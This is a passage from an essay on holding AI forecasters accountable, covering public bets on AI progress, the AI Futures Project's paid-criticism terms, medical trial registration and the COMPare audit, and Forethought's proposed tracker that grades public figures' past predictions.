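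In the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky got his money first because nobody could collect winnings after the end of the world. If the world survives, Caplan doubles his $100 over 13 years, a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If he could have earned 3% elsewhere, he breaks even with a 73% chance of being repaid. He therefore probably thought the risk was below 27%, which is a very loose limit. The small stake makes the bet even weaker evidence of his beliefs, since many people would pay $100 for the publicity.

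Christiano and Yudkowsky bet their reputations on whether an AI would win a gold medal. Both thought it unlikely, with Christiano giving it a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. AI did win gold, and Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour him by two to one on this subject. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or only about 1.1 to one.

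Alexander's bet shows why a judge is useful even when the stakes are low. In September 2022 he claimed he had already won, using images from Google's Imagen, but withdrew the claim when others disputed whether the images met the terms. He claimed victory again in 2025 with a much better image generator. Matthew Barnett, by contrast, conceded a bet against rapid AI progress in March 2023, almost three years before its deadline, because he thought he would probably lose.

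A few hand-picked bets cannot provide a reliable track record. A forecaster who wants bets to count as evidence should keep a full list, including offers nobody accepted.

### Paying people to find mistakes

The AI Futures Project also pays for criticism. According to its *About Us*, it offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The group also invites anyone who disagrees with a forecast to propose a bet, and many people had done so within weeks, according to its *AI 2027 Media, Reactions, Criticism*.

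The best-documented payment is the $500 that titotal received for critiquing the timelines model. It shows that the group will pay someone who publicly calls its work bad. But if the review took even 50 hours, the payment was $10 an hour, so it was probably more of a thank-you than an incentive.

The terms have two weaknesses. The authors decide what counts as an error, so a critic whose claim they reject cannot appeal. A critic also earns the same standard reward for finding a wrong date in a footnote as for finding a bug in the model, unless the bug changes an important forecast. A neutral judge and larger payments for errors that change the main result would give skilled reviewers more reason to take part. The group could also publish each claim with its decision, so readers could see which claims it rejected.

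### How medicine enforces a plan

Medical researchers have a stronger reason than goodwill to keep their promises, because a drug trial can measure many outcomes, and reporting only the favourable ones can make a useless drug look effective. If a trial tests 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would publish new trials only if the researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. Researchers need publications for their careers, so the rule gave them a reason to register. The registry entry includes the trial's main outcomes, and anyone can compare it with the published article.

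The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, tested whether the journals were making that comparison. The team checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, starting in October 2015. On average, the trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new.

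The COMPare team found problems that needed correcting in 58 of the 67 trials and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of these letters, with a median delay of 99 days. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to disclose changes to a trial's outcomes, but did not reliably enforce them. Some editors disputed COMPare's findings, partly because they considered registry entries less reliable than a trial's full plan.

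Legal penalties have not solved the problem either. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results in a public registry, usually within a year of finishing, and allows fines of over $10,000 a day for failing to do so. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials covered by the law's newer rules had met the deadline. The regulator sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021.

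A funder would be in the best position to enforce a similar rule for AI forecasts. It could require forecasters to register every prediction along with the grading method, and withhold 10% of a grant until they had graded the full list. On a $200,000 grant, a forecaster who never finished grading would lose $20,000. The funder would have to pay someone to check the grades against the list, since COMPare showed that a public registry may go unused.

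Medicine also sensibly lets researchers change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change. COMPare objected only to changes left undeclared in the articles. By that standard, the AI Futures Project did well in August when it disclosed the predictions it had dropped. An outside checker would still want the score with those predictions included.

### Forethought's reliability tracker

Registration works only for forecasters who need something from a funder or publisher, so it does not reach a chief executive who predicts AGI in an interview. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed a tool that would not require the speaker's cooperation. AI systems would collect public figures' past statements, check them against what happened, and show people a speaker's record when they come across a new claim by that speaker.

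The main attraction of AI agents is that they could search thousands of interviews and speeches, whereas COMPare needed a team of researchers to cover 67 trials. If the records became widely used, public figures would have a reason to be careful even when they had promised nothing. Voters and investors could also judge someone by their record on a particular subject rather than by their general fame.

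The existing scorecards show how difficult the grading would be. Claude did most of the analysis for *How did Leo do?* and Gemini checked it, while the AI Prophecy Index describes its assessments as AI-assisted. Yet one called Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction his clearest miss, and the other judged the prediction confirmed. More automation would not have resolved that disagreement, because the graders defined AI revenue differently.

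Random errors would also make people look more alike than they are. Suppose the tool grades 90% of predictions correctly, and is equally likely to make a mistake about a hit or a miss. Someone with a true hit rate of h would have an expected score of

0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.8h.

A forecaster who is right 70% of the time would score 66%, and one who is right 30% of the time would score 34%. Systematic errors would be worse, for example if the tool scored people more leniently when their statements had favourable press coverage.

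A simple reliability score could also discourage useful forecasts. If the tool ignored vague statements, people who mostly say what AI "could" do would have short but excellent records. The tool could instead show how many of a person's claims were too vague to grade, so that vagueness counts against them.

Forethought's idea would be easiest to try on statements that name a date, made by AI companies and their executives, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are few enough for people to check every grade. Each entry could show the exact quotation, the definition the grader used and what other forecasters expected at the time. The speaker could reply, and an independent editor could rule on disputes. No one should get an overall score until they have enough graded predictions to tell skill from luck, which would take many years for most executives.
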